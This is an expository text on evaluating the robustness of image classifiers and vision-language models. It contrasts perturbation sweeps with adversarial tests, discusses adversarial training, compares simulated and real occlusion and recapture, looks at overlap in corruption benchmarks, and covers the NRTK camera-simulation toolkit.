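The columns show $R_{\text{avg}}$, $R_{\text{shared}}$ and $R_{\text{worst}}$ for a budget of three alterations. $R_{\text{shared}}$ and $R_{\text{worst}}$ differ because each alteration causes errors on some images that the others don't.

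### What each test can establish

| | Perturbation sweep | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the alteration | the tester, in advance | a search that responds to the model |
| Images | the same for every model | usually different for each model |
| Access needed | the model's answers | often its scores or weights, sometimes only its answers |
| What a failure shows | how often the model fails in the stated conditions | that at least one permitted alteration makes it fail |
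| What finding no failure shows | failures are probably rare in those conditions | this search found none |

The weak point of adversarial testing is that its result depends on how well the search finds changes that make the network fail. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. One network got 41.8 percent of the images right against a 10-step search, 33.5 percent against a 20-step search, and none against a different kind of search. Someone who had run only the 10-step search would have thought this network fairly robust. Calculating the exact adversarial accuracy takes too much computation for networks of practical size, so a published figure is normally an upper limit that a better search may lower.

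A sweep has a similar limit as a measure of the worst case. Saxena and colleagues report worst-case drops on MMBench of 26.3 to 33.9 points, depending on the model. Apart from sampling error, these are only lower bounds on the worst possible loss, because a setting outside the grid could cause a larger drop, and so could choosing a different setting for each image. A tester who has saved all the answers can calculate the loss from choosing the worst setting for each image, across the benchmark's 133 combinations of alteration and severity, by counting the images the model got right under every combination. This doesn't require running the model again.

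### A failure region that random tests miss

Suppose a model fails in a region that covers 0.1 percent of the conditions it will meet. A tester draws 1,000 conditions at random. The probability that every draw misses the region is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

So the tester has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failures. Reducing this chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 draws, or about 3 million if the region covers one condition in a million.

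A directed search may need far fewer model calls than random draws to find the region where the model fails. This works if the model's score for the right answer falls gradually near the region, because the search can move toward lower scores. If the score drops abruptly, the search may do no better than random draws.

However, the search doesn't reveal how large the failing region is. It could return the same image whether the region covers 0.1 percent of conditions or 10 percent. For a camera that processes 10,000 images a day, that would mean either 10 failures a day or 1,000. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) make the same objection to measuring robustness by the distance to the nearest failure, because that distance reveals little about how common failures are.

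Their own method, multi-level splitting, searches for failures and estimates their frequency at the same time. In a simplified version with 1,000 samples, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 alterations at random and calculate how close each one comes to making a wrong class win.
2. Keep the 100 that come closest.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy at random. The moves follow a rule that keeps the copies representative of all alterations that come at least this close to failure.
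4. Repeat until the alterations that remain are failures.

Each round keeps a tenth of the samples, so if the kept samples are failures after three rounds, the estimated frequency is $0.1^3$, or 0.1 percent. Estimating a frequency of one in a million takes six rounds. Each round needs several model calls per sample, but the total number of calls is much lower than with random sampling. The tester also needs the model's class scores, because its answers alone don't show how close an alteration came to causing a failure.

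### Cases that are hard to classify

Testers can identify an adversarial example by checking whether the alteration counts towards the result because this particular model failed on it. If it does, the result describes the worst case, and the tester can't read it as a failure rate. People often look for an invisible change or an artificial pattern instead, but neither is a reliable sign.

Compression is an easy case for this criterion. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception network on noisy images and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It classified 57 percent of the images correctly when they added the noise themselves, but only 10 percent when they used the published files, which also have light JPEG compression. People can hardly see the difference, but nobody chose the compression for its effect on this network, so the drop in accuracy is an ordinary corruption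 result.

The share of fragile crops that Srivastava and colleagues found in natural photographs isn't an adversarial result either, because they counted every crop of a given size, fragile or not. A tester could get an adversarial result from the same data by reporting the share of photographs with at least one crop that the network gets wrong. With thousands of crops per photograph, that share could be close to 100 percent even if most crops are harmless.

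Taking the worst result from many random alterations is a crude adversarial search. Suppose a tester applies 100 random noise patterns to an image, one at a time, and counts the image as correct only if the model gets all 100 versions right. If each pattern has a 1 percent chance of causing an error, the image has only a 37 percent chance of passing. With 10 patterns, it would have a 90 percent chance. The score therefore depends on the number of patterns and means little unless the tester reports that number.

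Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a requirement between the average and the worst case, that a model be right under most alterations of an image rather than all. If $\rho$ is the share of failures the tester tolerates, the score is

$$P_{(x,y)}\Big(P_{c \sim C}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big) \ge 1 - \rho\Big)$$

Unlike the worst result in 100 draws, this score has a fixed value, and more draws only make the estimate more accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured it for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under small random changes, using only images that the network classified correctly when unaltered. The network stayed correct under at least 90 percent of the changes for 95.0 percent of these images, and under at least 99 percent of the changes for 89.8 percent of them. For every image, however, a directed search found a change that caused an error.

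In the benchmark by Stimberg and colleagues, all models get the same images, but the score is a worst case, since a model must classify an image correctly under all three edits to get credit for it. Stimberg and colleagues set the strength of each edit by searching for the settings that most reduced the accuracy of one network, a version of Google's Big Transfer. That network later got only 22.7 percent of the images right under all three edits. Its low score may be partly due to this selection, so comparing it with the other models is not entirely fair.

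Even an unaltered photograph can be adversarial in this sense. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 natural photographs that people recognise about 90 percent of the time. It includes only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong and for which it gave the right class a low probability. ResNet-50's accuracy on the set therefore reflects how the photographs were selected, not how often it fails on natural photographs in general. For an unrelated model, the set is a hard but fixed test.

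Searches over pose or lighting look like sweeps because they use conditions that could really occur. PoseExaminer's search moves towards poses that produce larger errors, so it is adversarial even though every pose is physically possible. To find out how often the model will fail, the tester has to draw poses from a realistic distribution or use a method such as multi-level splitting. *PRoA* (Zhang, 2022) is another option for alterations produced by a function, as opposed to arbitrary changes to pixels. It bounds the probability of failure with a stated confidence and needs no access to the model's internals.

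Bisection also chooses each setting based on the model's previous results, but it isn't adversarial. It uses passes as much as failures to find the setting at which the model goes from passing to failing.

### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that failures on random noise and failures on adversarial images have the same source. If a model misclassifies even a few noisy versions of an image, it should also misclassify some images that are very close to the clean one.

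The argument starts with a linear model, for which a flat plane separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Let $d$ be the distance from a clean image to this plane. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the image in a random direction, and only the part of the movement that points straight at the plane matters. That part also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that it exceeds $d$, so

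$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $t$. For an error rate of 1 percent with $\sigma = 0.1$, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23.

The total distance the noise moves an image, however, grows with the number of pixel values $n$ and is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ a typical noisy version is about 5.54 from the original. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it. This is because random noise spreads its movement over thousands of directions, nearly all of them harmless, while an adversarial search can put all of its movement into the harmful direction.

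Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1 percent of the time and searched for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the linear prediction, but the fit is rough for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the nearest error was 0.246. Their search found an error at 0.189, and another search found one with a different wrong class at only 0.024.

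For noisy images, the link can be proved without assuming a linear model. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if the error rate in noise is $\mu$ and below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, which is 0.23 with the figures above. No training method can avoid this without reducing the errors in noise. For clean images, the link has only been observed in the networks tested. Ford and colleagues report an exception, a network trained on handwritten digits that became robust to small adversarial changes without improving on noise.

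*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found that, on a controlled visual task, ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the adversarial search to images that the task itself could produce reduced these errors by 90 percent, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The noise result supports a link between noise and adversarial errors, but the difference in where the errors occur means that ordinary test errors are a poor guide to what an adversarial search will find.

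### Whether gains carry over

If the two kinds of failure have a common source, training against one might help with the other. Adversarial training searches for altered images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The next table shows three versions of a ResNet-18 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The random changes alter each pixel by at most 3 or 12 percent of its range.

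| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Right before and after random 3% changes (%) | Right before and after random 12% changes (%) | Right under directed search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 0 |
| With random noise | 94.2 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 46.3 |

Training with random noise helped with random changes but gave no protection against the search. The linear model explains why. Uniform random changes of up to 0.03 per value have a standard deviation of about 0.017. Even if only one in a billion noisy versions failed, the nearest error would be about six standard deviations away, or 0.10. A search that may change all 3,072 values by 0.03 can move the image by as much as 1.66. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on noisy images and still fail completely under a search.

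Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to random changes "for free", but they count only the images that each network classifies correctly when clean. On that measure, the adversarially trained network keeps 99.6 percent of its right answers under the 3 percent changes, and the ordinary network keeps 97.6 percent. However, the adversarially trained network classifies fewer clean images correctly. When the results are multiplied by clean accuracy, as in the table, it is 9 points behind the ordinary network under small changes and far ahead under large ones. A network trained with Gaussian noise did about as well under the large changes, at 79.6 percent, and kept a clean accuracy of 93.3 percent. On these results, adversarial training is hard to justify for someone who expects only random noise.

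The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the kind of alteration. In tests by Ford and colleagues, it helped with noise and blur but made the network worse in fog, and it lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. Stimberg and colleagues found that adversarial training made models less robust to drastic edits, and that training on those edits gave no robustness to small adversarial changes. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions. Part of the disagreement may come from averaging over different corruptions, since the gains are clearest for alterations that resemble the small pixel changes used in training.

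Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check supposed defences against adversarial examples. The failed defences they examined made adversarial examples harder to find without removing the errors, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that others had already defeated, made a network's answers considerably more stable under ordinary perturbations. A defence that doesn't help with noise therefore deserves suspicion, but passing the noise test doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a search for adversarial examples.

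Researchers are still trying to get both kinds of robustness from one training method. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), a recent attempt, says that earlier methods aimed at random changes struggle to remain competitive against directed searches. A hybrid method in PRBench came close, classifying 44.0 percent of images correctly under the directed search and 86.4 percent of unaltered images, but it took more than 50 times as long to train as an ordinary network.

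### Evidence on vision-language models

Many VLMs process images with CLIP or a similar encoder, and some researchers have fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images to make these systems more secure. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including six of these "robust" versions. On average, the robust versions did worse than ordinary CLIP both on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs (34.2 percent right), and on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a sticker with the wrong name (31.6 percent right). Protection against tiny pixel changes didn't carry over to difficult photographs or misleading text.

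Jia and colleagues report that the robust versions often lose accuracy on standard benchmarks too, so some of the gap may be a general loss of ability. They mainly tested image encoders with added components, not complete VLMs, and didn't increase the severity of any alteration in steps. Saxena and colleagues did test complete VLMs at several severities, but without a directed search. So neither study can establish whether the VLMs that tolerate the most blur or noise are also the hardest to fool deliberately. Finding out would require running both a severity sweep and a directed search on the same models and images, with the same limit on how far each image may change.

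## Whether results on altered images hold for real conditions

The conditions in a perturbation sweep are usually simulated. To test a model in fog, for example, testers use a program to add a pale haze to photographs taken on clear days. People who use the result want to know how the model will perform in real fog, so they assume that a model that handles simulated fog will also handle real fog.

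This assumption has three versions:

- **Size.** If artificial fog lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points, real fog will lower it by about 10 points.
- **Ranking.** The model that does best in artificial fog will also do best in real fog.
- **Images.** The scenes that a model gets wrong in artificial fog are the ones it will get wrong in real fog.

Someone who has to guarantee 95 percent accuracy needs the size to carry over, while someone choosing between two models needs only the ranking.

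### The size of the drop

Artificial occlusion can be compared directly with real occlusion, because objects in ordinary videos often partly hide each other. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw and colleagues cropped about 88,000 images of 23 kinds of object, such as dogs, parrots and zebras, from videos. Each object came labeled as unoccluded, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. They trained networks on the unoccluded crops, then tested them on crops with real occluders and on unoccluded crops with artificial occluders added by a program. The table gives percent accuracy when up to half of the object was hidden.

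| Network | Nothing hidden | Real occluder | Black box | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 58.7 |
| ViT | 80.0 | 65.9 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| DeiT | 86.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Swin | 89.1 | 75.1 | 88.2 | 85.5 |

Real occluders lowered the accuracy of all 14 networks tested by 13 to 16 points, while black boxes lowered it by 0 to 43. A tester who relied on black boxes would have expected Swin, a vision transformer, to lose one point, but it lost 14 with real occluders.

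The occluders may not be the only cause of this difference. The artificially occluded images were made by adding something to the unoccluded crops, but the images with real occluders are different photographs, which may also be blurrier or more crowded. Real occluders may also hide more of the object on average, since "up to half" is a broad category. People did worse with real occluders too, and their accuracy fell from 94.7 to 86.2 percent on a subset without small or blurry images. The drop caused by black boxes is therefore a poor estimate of the drop in real scenes, though the boxes aren't necessarily too easy.

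Results on artificially corrupted images can still help predict accuracy under real conditions if a tester calibrates them. Wei and colleagues did this with two existing collections of rephotographed ImageNet images. One contains 1,000 images displayed on a screen and photographed under 54 combinations of lighting and camera settings, and the other contains prints of the same images photographed under 162 combinations. The researchers predicted the accuracy of 44 classifiers under the milder of these conditions. Predictions based only on accuracy on unaltered images were off by an average of 4.9 points for screens and 6.6 for prints. Adding the classifiers' results on artificially corrupted images reduced the average errors to 2.7 and 3.0 points.

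Wei and colleagues made these predictions by fitting a formula to the real results of other groups of classifiers. Researchers therefore have to measure several models under the real condition before they can use results on altered images to predict another model's accuracy.

### The ranking of models

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models. They ranked the 14 networks six times, once with real occluders and once with each of five artificial ones, and found that the rankings clearly agreed more than random ones would. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), their results correspond to 0.91 for objects up to half hidden and 0.84 for objects more than half hidden.

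However, five of the six rankings come from artificial occluders, so they could agree with each other without matching the ranking from real ones. The 14 networks are also variants of only seven designs. ViT, the original vision transformer, came eighth with real occluders but last with every artificial type. A tester using black boxes would have chosen VGG-16 over ViT because it scored 34 points higher, although ViT was 5 points better with real occluders.

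Much of the agreement between the artificial and real rankings probably comes from clean accuracy. For objects up to half hidden, clean accuracy predicted the real ranking better than artificial occlusion did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.71 to 0.88. For objects more than half hidden, black boxes did about as well as clean accuracy, with correlations of 0.95 for black boxes and 0.93 for clean accuracy.

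Evaluating a robustness test fairly means checking whether it predicts more about performance in real conditions than clean accuracy does. Wei and colleagues trace this comparison partly to 2020 work by Taori and colleagues on "effective robustness", which is how much better a model does on changed images than its clean accuracy would predict.

Another way to check rankings is to test whether a training method that helps with artificial alterations also helps with real photographs. For *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) collected 2,632 photographs of ten kinds of object, each differing from the training images in only one respect, such as the weather or the object's shape. The methods they tested included AugMix, which blends each training image with strongly altered copies and is known to help with artificial corruptions. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in percent.

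| Training | Ordinary photographs | Unusual weather | Unusual texture | Unusual surroundings | Unusual shape | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| AugMix | 87.6 | 75.2 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 73.0 | 73.3 |

AugMix reduced the performance drop in unusual weather from 16.0 to 12.4 points, so some of the benefit carried over to real conditions. It did not help with unusual shapes and poses. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because such training changes how objects look but not their geometry. Tests with noise, blur and artificial weather probably have the same limitation, so a model that does well on them may still fail on a car lying on its side.

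### Which images will fail

Physical tests are expensive, so a tester may recapture only some of the images. Wei and colleagues asked whether testers can use artificial alterations to identify the images on which models are most likely to fail. They studied 44 classifiers, ranging from AlexNet to recent models with billions of parameters.

They made 18 altered versions of each image, using nine corruptions such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression at two severities. For an image that the classifier got right when clean, the score is the average probability it gives the correct class across the 18 versions:

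$$U_i = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{c=1}^{18} p\big(y_i \mid A_c(I_i)\big)$$

Here $A_c(I_i)$ is image $I_i$ after alteration $c$, and $y_i$ is its correct class. A low score means high risk. The tester recaptures the 20 percent of images with the lowest scores and counts how many of the harmful flips are among them. The results under mild conditions were as follows.

| How to choose 20% of the images | Failures found, screens (%) | Failures found, prints (%) |
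|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 20 |
| Lowest confidence on the clean image | 58 | 36 |
| Lowest average over 18 small changes, such as flips and shifts | 60 | 37 |
| Lowest average over 18 corruptions | 67 | 45 |

For example, suppose a classifier gets 400 clean images right but fails on 144 of them after print recapture, which matches the average failure rate of 36% under mild conditions. If the tester can recapture only 80 of the images, choosing them at random would find about 29 failures, choosing by clean confidence about 51, and choosing by the corruption score about 65.

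The score is predictive because it is specific to each image and doesn't just identify difficult classes. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image of the same class, most of the predictive power disappeared.

It isn't clear, however, that the corruptions work because they resemble what a camera does. They were also stronger than the flips and shifts, and any sufficiently strong disturbance might reveal which images a classifier only just gets right. Of the images the classifiers had got right, they failed on average on 2 percent after the small changes, 6 percent after the milder corruptions and 14 percent after the stronger ones. The nine stronger corruptions alone did about as well as all 18.

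The method also stops working when conditions get bad enough. Wei and colleagues called a condition mild if the classifiers averaged at least 40 percent accuracy, severe if they averaged between 20 and 40 percent, and extreme below that. The last two columns show how often a score correctly ranks a pair of images, one that failed and one that didn't. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Recapture | Number of conditions | Images that failed (%) | Ranked correctly by clean confidence (%) | Ranked correctly by corruption score (%) |
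|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mild | 44 | 17 | 78 | 85 |
| Screen, severe | 5 | 68 | 59 | 65 |
| Screen, extreme | 5 | 91 | 54 | 58 |
| Print, mild | 51 | 36 | 68 | 80 |
| Print, severe | 25 | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| Print, extreme | 86 | 96 | 50 | 51 |

More than half of the print conditions were extreme, and nearly every image failed in them, so the score was hardly better than guessing at predicting which images would fail. Wei and colleagues also haven't yet had people check whether the recaptures are still recognisable. Some of the extreme ones may be too dark or washed out for anyone to identify.

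The 67 and 45 percent figures are averages for one pool of images. The researchers got a similar result when they repeated the test on the other half of that pool, but they haven't tried it on new images. Recaptures also only partly reproduce real conditions. Photographing a flat picture adds the effects of a camera and lighting, but it can't put fog between near and distant objects or show a dog from a new angle. Like the other comparisons with real images above, the study tests models that classify images or locate objects in them, not VLMs that answer in text.

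### Alterations that measure the same weakness

A benchmark's average score can also be misleading if several of its alterations test nearly the same thing. A model that handles one kind of noise well will probably handle two other kinds well too, so averaging over all the alterations counts the same strength three times.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by training. They train three copies of a network, one on clean images, one partly on images with corruption 1, and one partly on images with corruption 2. If training on one corruption also helps with the other, the two overlap. Let $R_c^m$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

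$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1} - R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{m_2} - R_2^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2} - R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{m_1} - R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where "std" is the network trained on clean images. Each fraction compares the indirect benefit of training on the other corruption with the direct benefit of training on the corruption itself.

For example, suppose the standard network keeps 50 percent of its accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 90 percent, and training on noise raises it to 70 percent. The indirect benefit is 20 points and the direct benefit is 40, so the first fraction is 0.5. If the second fraction is 0.3, the overlapping score is 0.4. Two identical corruptions score 1, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one gives no benefit under the other.

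Laugros and colleagues calculated overlap scores for every pair of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, overlapped considerably. Eight of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, blur or pixelation, so these dominate the benchmark's average.

They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions that others had trained to be more robust. The table gives corruption errors in percent, where lower is better. An "obstruction" is a square of one random shade that covers 5 to 29 percent of the image. This type of corruption had no overlap with any in ImageNet-C.

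| Version of ResNet-50 | Noise, blur and pixelation | The other seven corruptions | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 72 |

All three robust versions improved more on the eight overlapping corruptions than on the other seven. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to researchers having used the benchmark to judge these methods, but noise and blur may also be easier to train against. The choice of corruptions affects which model scores better. ANT does better than AugMix on average over all 15 corruptions, but AugMix would do better if noise, blur and pixelation made up less than a third of the test. ANT and DeepAugment were also worse than the standard network at recognizing images partly covered by a plain square, so a good score on ImageNet-C doesn't imply robustness to occlusion.

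Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with those already there. That makes sense for a general benchmark, but a benchmark for a camera that often produces blurred pictures can reasonably give blur a large weight.

### Training on the test's alterations

Overlap also makes it hard to keep a test independent of a model's training. Even if a developer leaves the test's exact alterations out of the training data, training on similar ones can raise the score. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on camera-shake blur helped with out-of-focus blur. Such a gain shows that the model handles blur better, but it is weak evidence that the model will handle kinds of damage unlike those in its training. Wei and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Mintun and colleagues, among others, for the related point that robustness to artificial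 alterations need not carry over to changes that look different.

Kassaw and colleagues may have found a case where results on altered images did not hold for real conditions. Deep Feature Augmentation, a training method meant to help with occlusion, had done well in its original tests, which used the same artificial occluders for training and testing. Kassaw and colleagues trained on different occluders and tested on real ones. With up to half of the object hidden, a ResNeXt-50 network got 64.3 percent right with the method and 66.5 percent without it. They suggest that the change of occluders may explain the difference from the original results, though they also had to recreate parts of the method.

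When comparing models, a tester should therefore find out which alterations each one was trained on and include in the test some alterations unlike any of those. This is difficult when developers don't publish their training methods.

### Tying a sweep to a camera

Knowing how a model performs at "blur, severity 3" doesn't help an engineer much in choosing a camera. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, or NRTK (2026), is open-source software that instead alters test images according to camera settings and atmospheric conditions. Its developer, the company Kitware, argues in NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* that ordinary image-editing libraries can rotate a picture or add noise but don't model the physics of a particular sensor. NRTK uses the pyBSM library to model how light travels to the camera and how the sensor turns it into an image.

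The engineer can vary focal length, aperture diameter or pixel pitch (the distance between neighbouring pixels on the sensor). OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* explains that a perturber makes one alteration, such as halving the brightness, and a perturbation factory produces the steps of a sweep by generating a series of perturbers with different settings.

Simple optics show why camera settings are useful units. An object of width $L$ at a distance $d$ has a width in pixels of about

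$$w = \frac{L f}{d\,p}$$

where $f$ is the focal length and $p$ the pixel pitch. With a focal length of 200 millimetres and a pixel pitch of 5 micrometres, a boat 6 metres wide and 2 kilometres away is 120 pixels wide. If a sweep shows that the model needs at least 40 pixels, it can detect the boat up to 6 kilometres away. A 100-millimetre lens would halve that to 3 kilometres. These distances assume clear air and a sharp image.

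A sweep over a camera setting may change several properties of the image at once. For example, a smaller aperture makes the picture noisier by letting in less light, and it also blurs fine detail. The same would happen with a real camera, so the result is useful for choosing an aperture. But an engineer needs separate sweeps over noise and blur to find out which one caused the failures. A simulation can't restore detail that the original photograph lacks, so it is better suited to imitating a worse camera than a better one.

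Results also depend on how the detections in altered images are scored. In NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*, an example that shifts, rotates and crops a photograph, an object detector first finds 23 objects, including 15 cars, in the unaltered picture. These detections serve as the right answers for the altered versions. This saves labelling the objects by hand and shows how much the detector's output changes. But if the detector misses a car in the original and finds it in an altered version, the correct detection counts as a false alarm. An engineer who has to meet a required accuracy therefore still needs labels that people have checked.

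### What physical tests must supply

Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2025) describes the toolkit as an early-stage evaluation tool that helps users find where they need to test more thoroughly. Kitware doesn't present it as a replacement for tests in real conditions. Kitware also lists studies from 2026 that used the toolkit, including one on water droplets on a lens and one on overhead images. The droplet study and part of the overhead study used data that isn't public, so outsiders can't fully check either study.

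Engineers have to calibrate simulated results against real photographs. If a simulated sweep puts a model's boundary at a certain level of darkness, they can take real photographs at that level and at slightly brighter and darker ones, then compare the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy in the simulation. If the model does worse on the real photographs, the boundary has to move towards brighter conditions. Engineers also need data from real use on how often each level of darkness occurs, because simulating a camera can't provide it.

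If physical tests are expensive, the engineer can use the corruption score to choose some of the images to test, but the failure rate among those images will be much higher than the overall rate. In the print example, the classifier failed on 65 of the 80 highest-risk images, or 81 percent, but on 36 percent of all 400. To estimate the overall rate, the engineer also has to test a random sample of the other 320 images. If the classifier fails on 20 of 80 sampled images, or 25 percent, the estimate is 0.2 × 81 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36 percent. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8 because the highest-risk images make up a fifth of the total.
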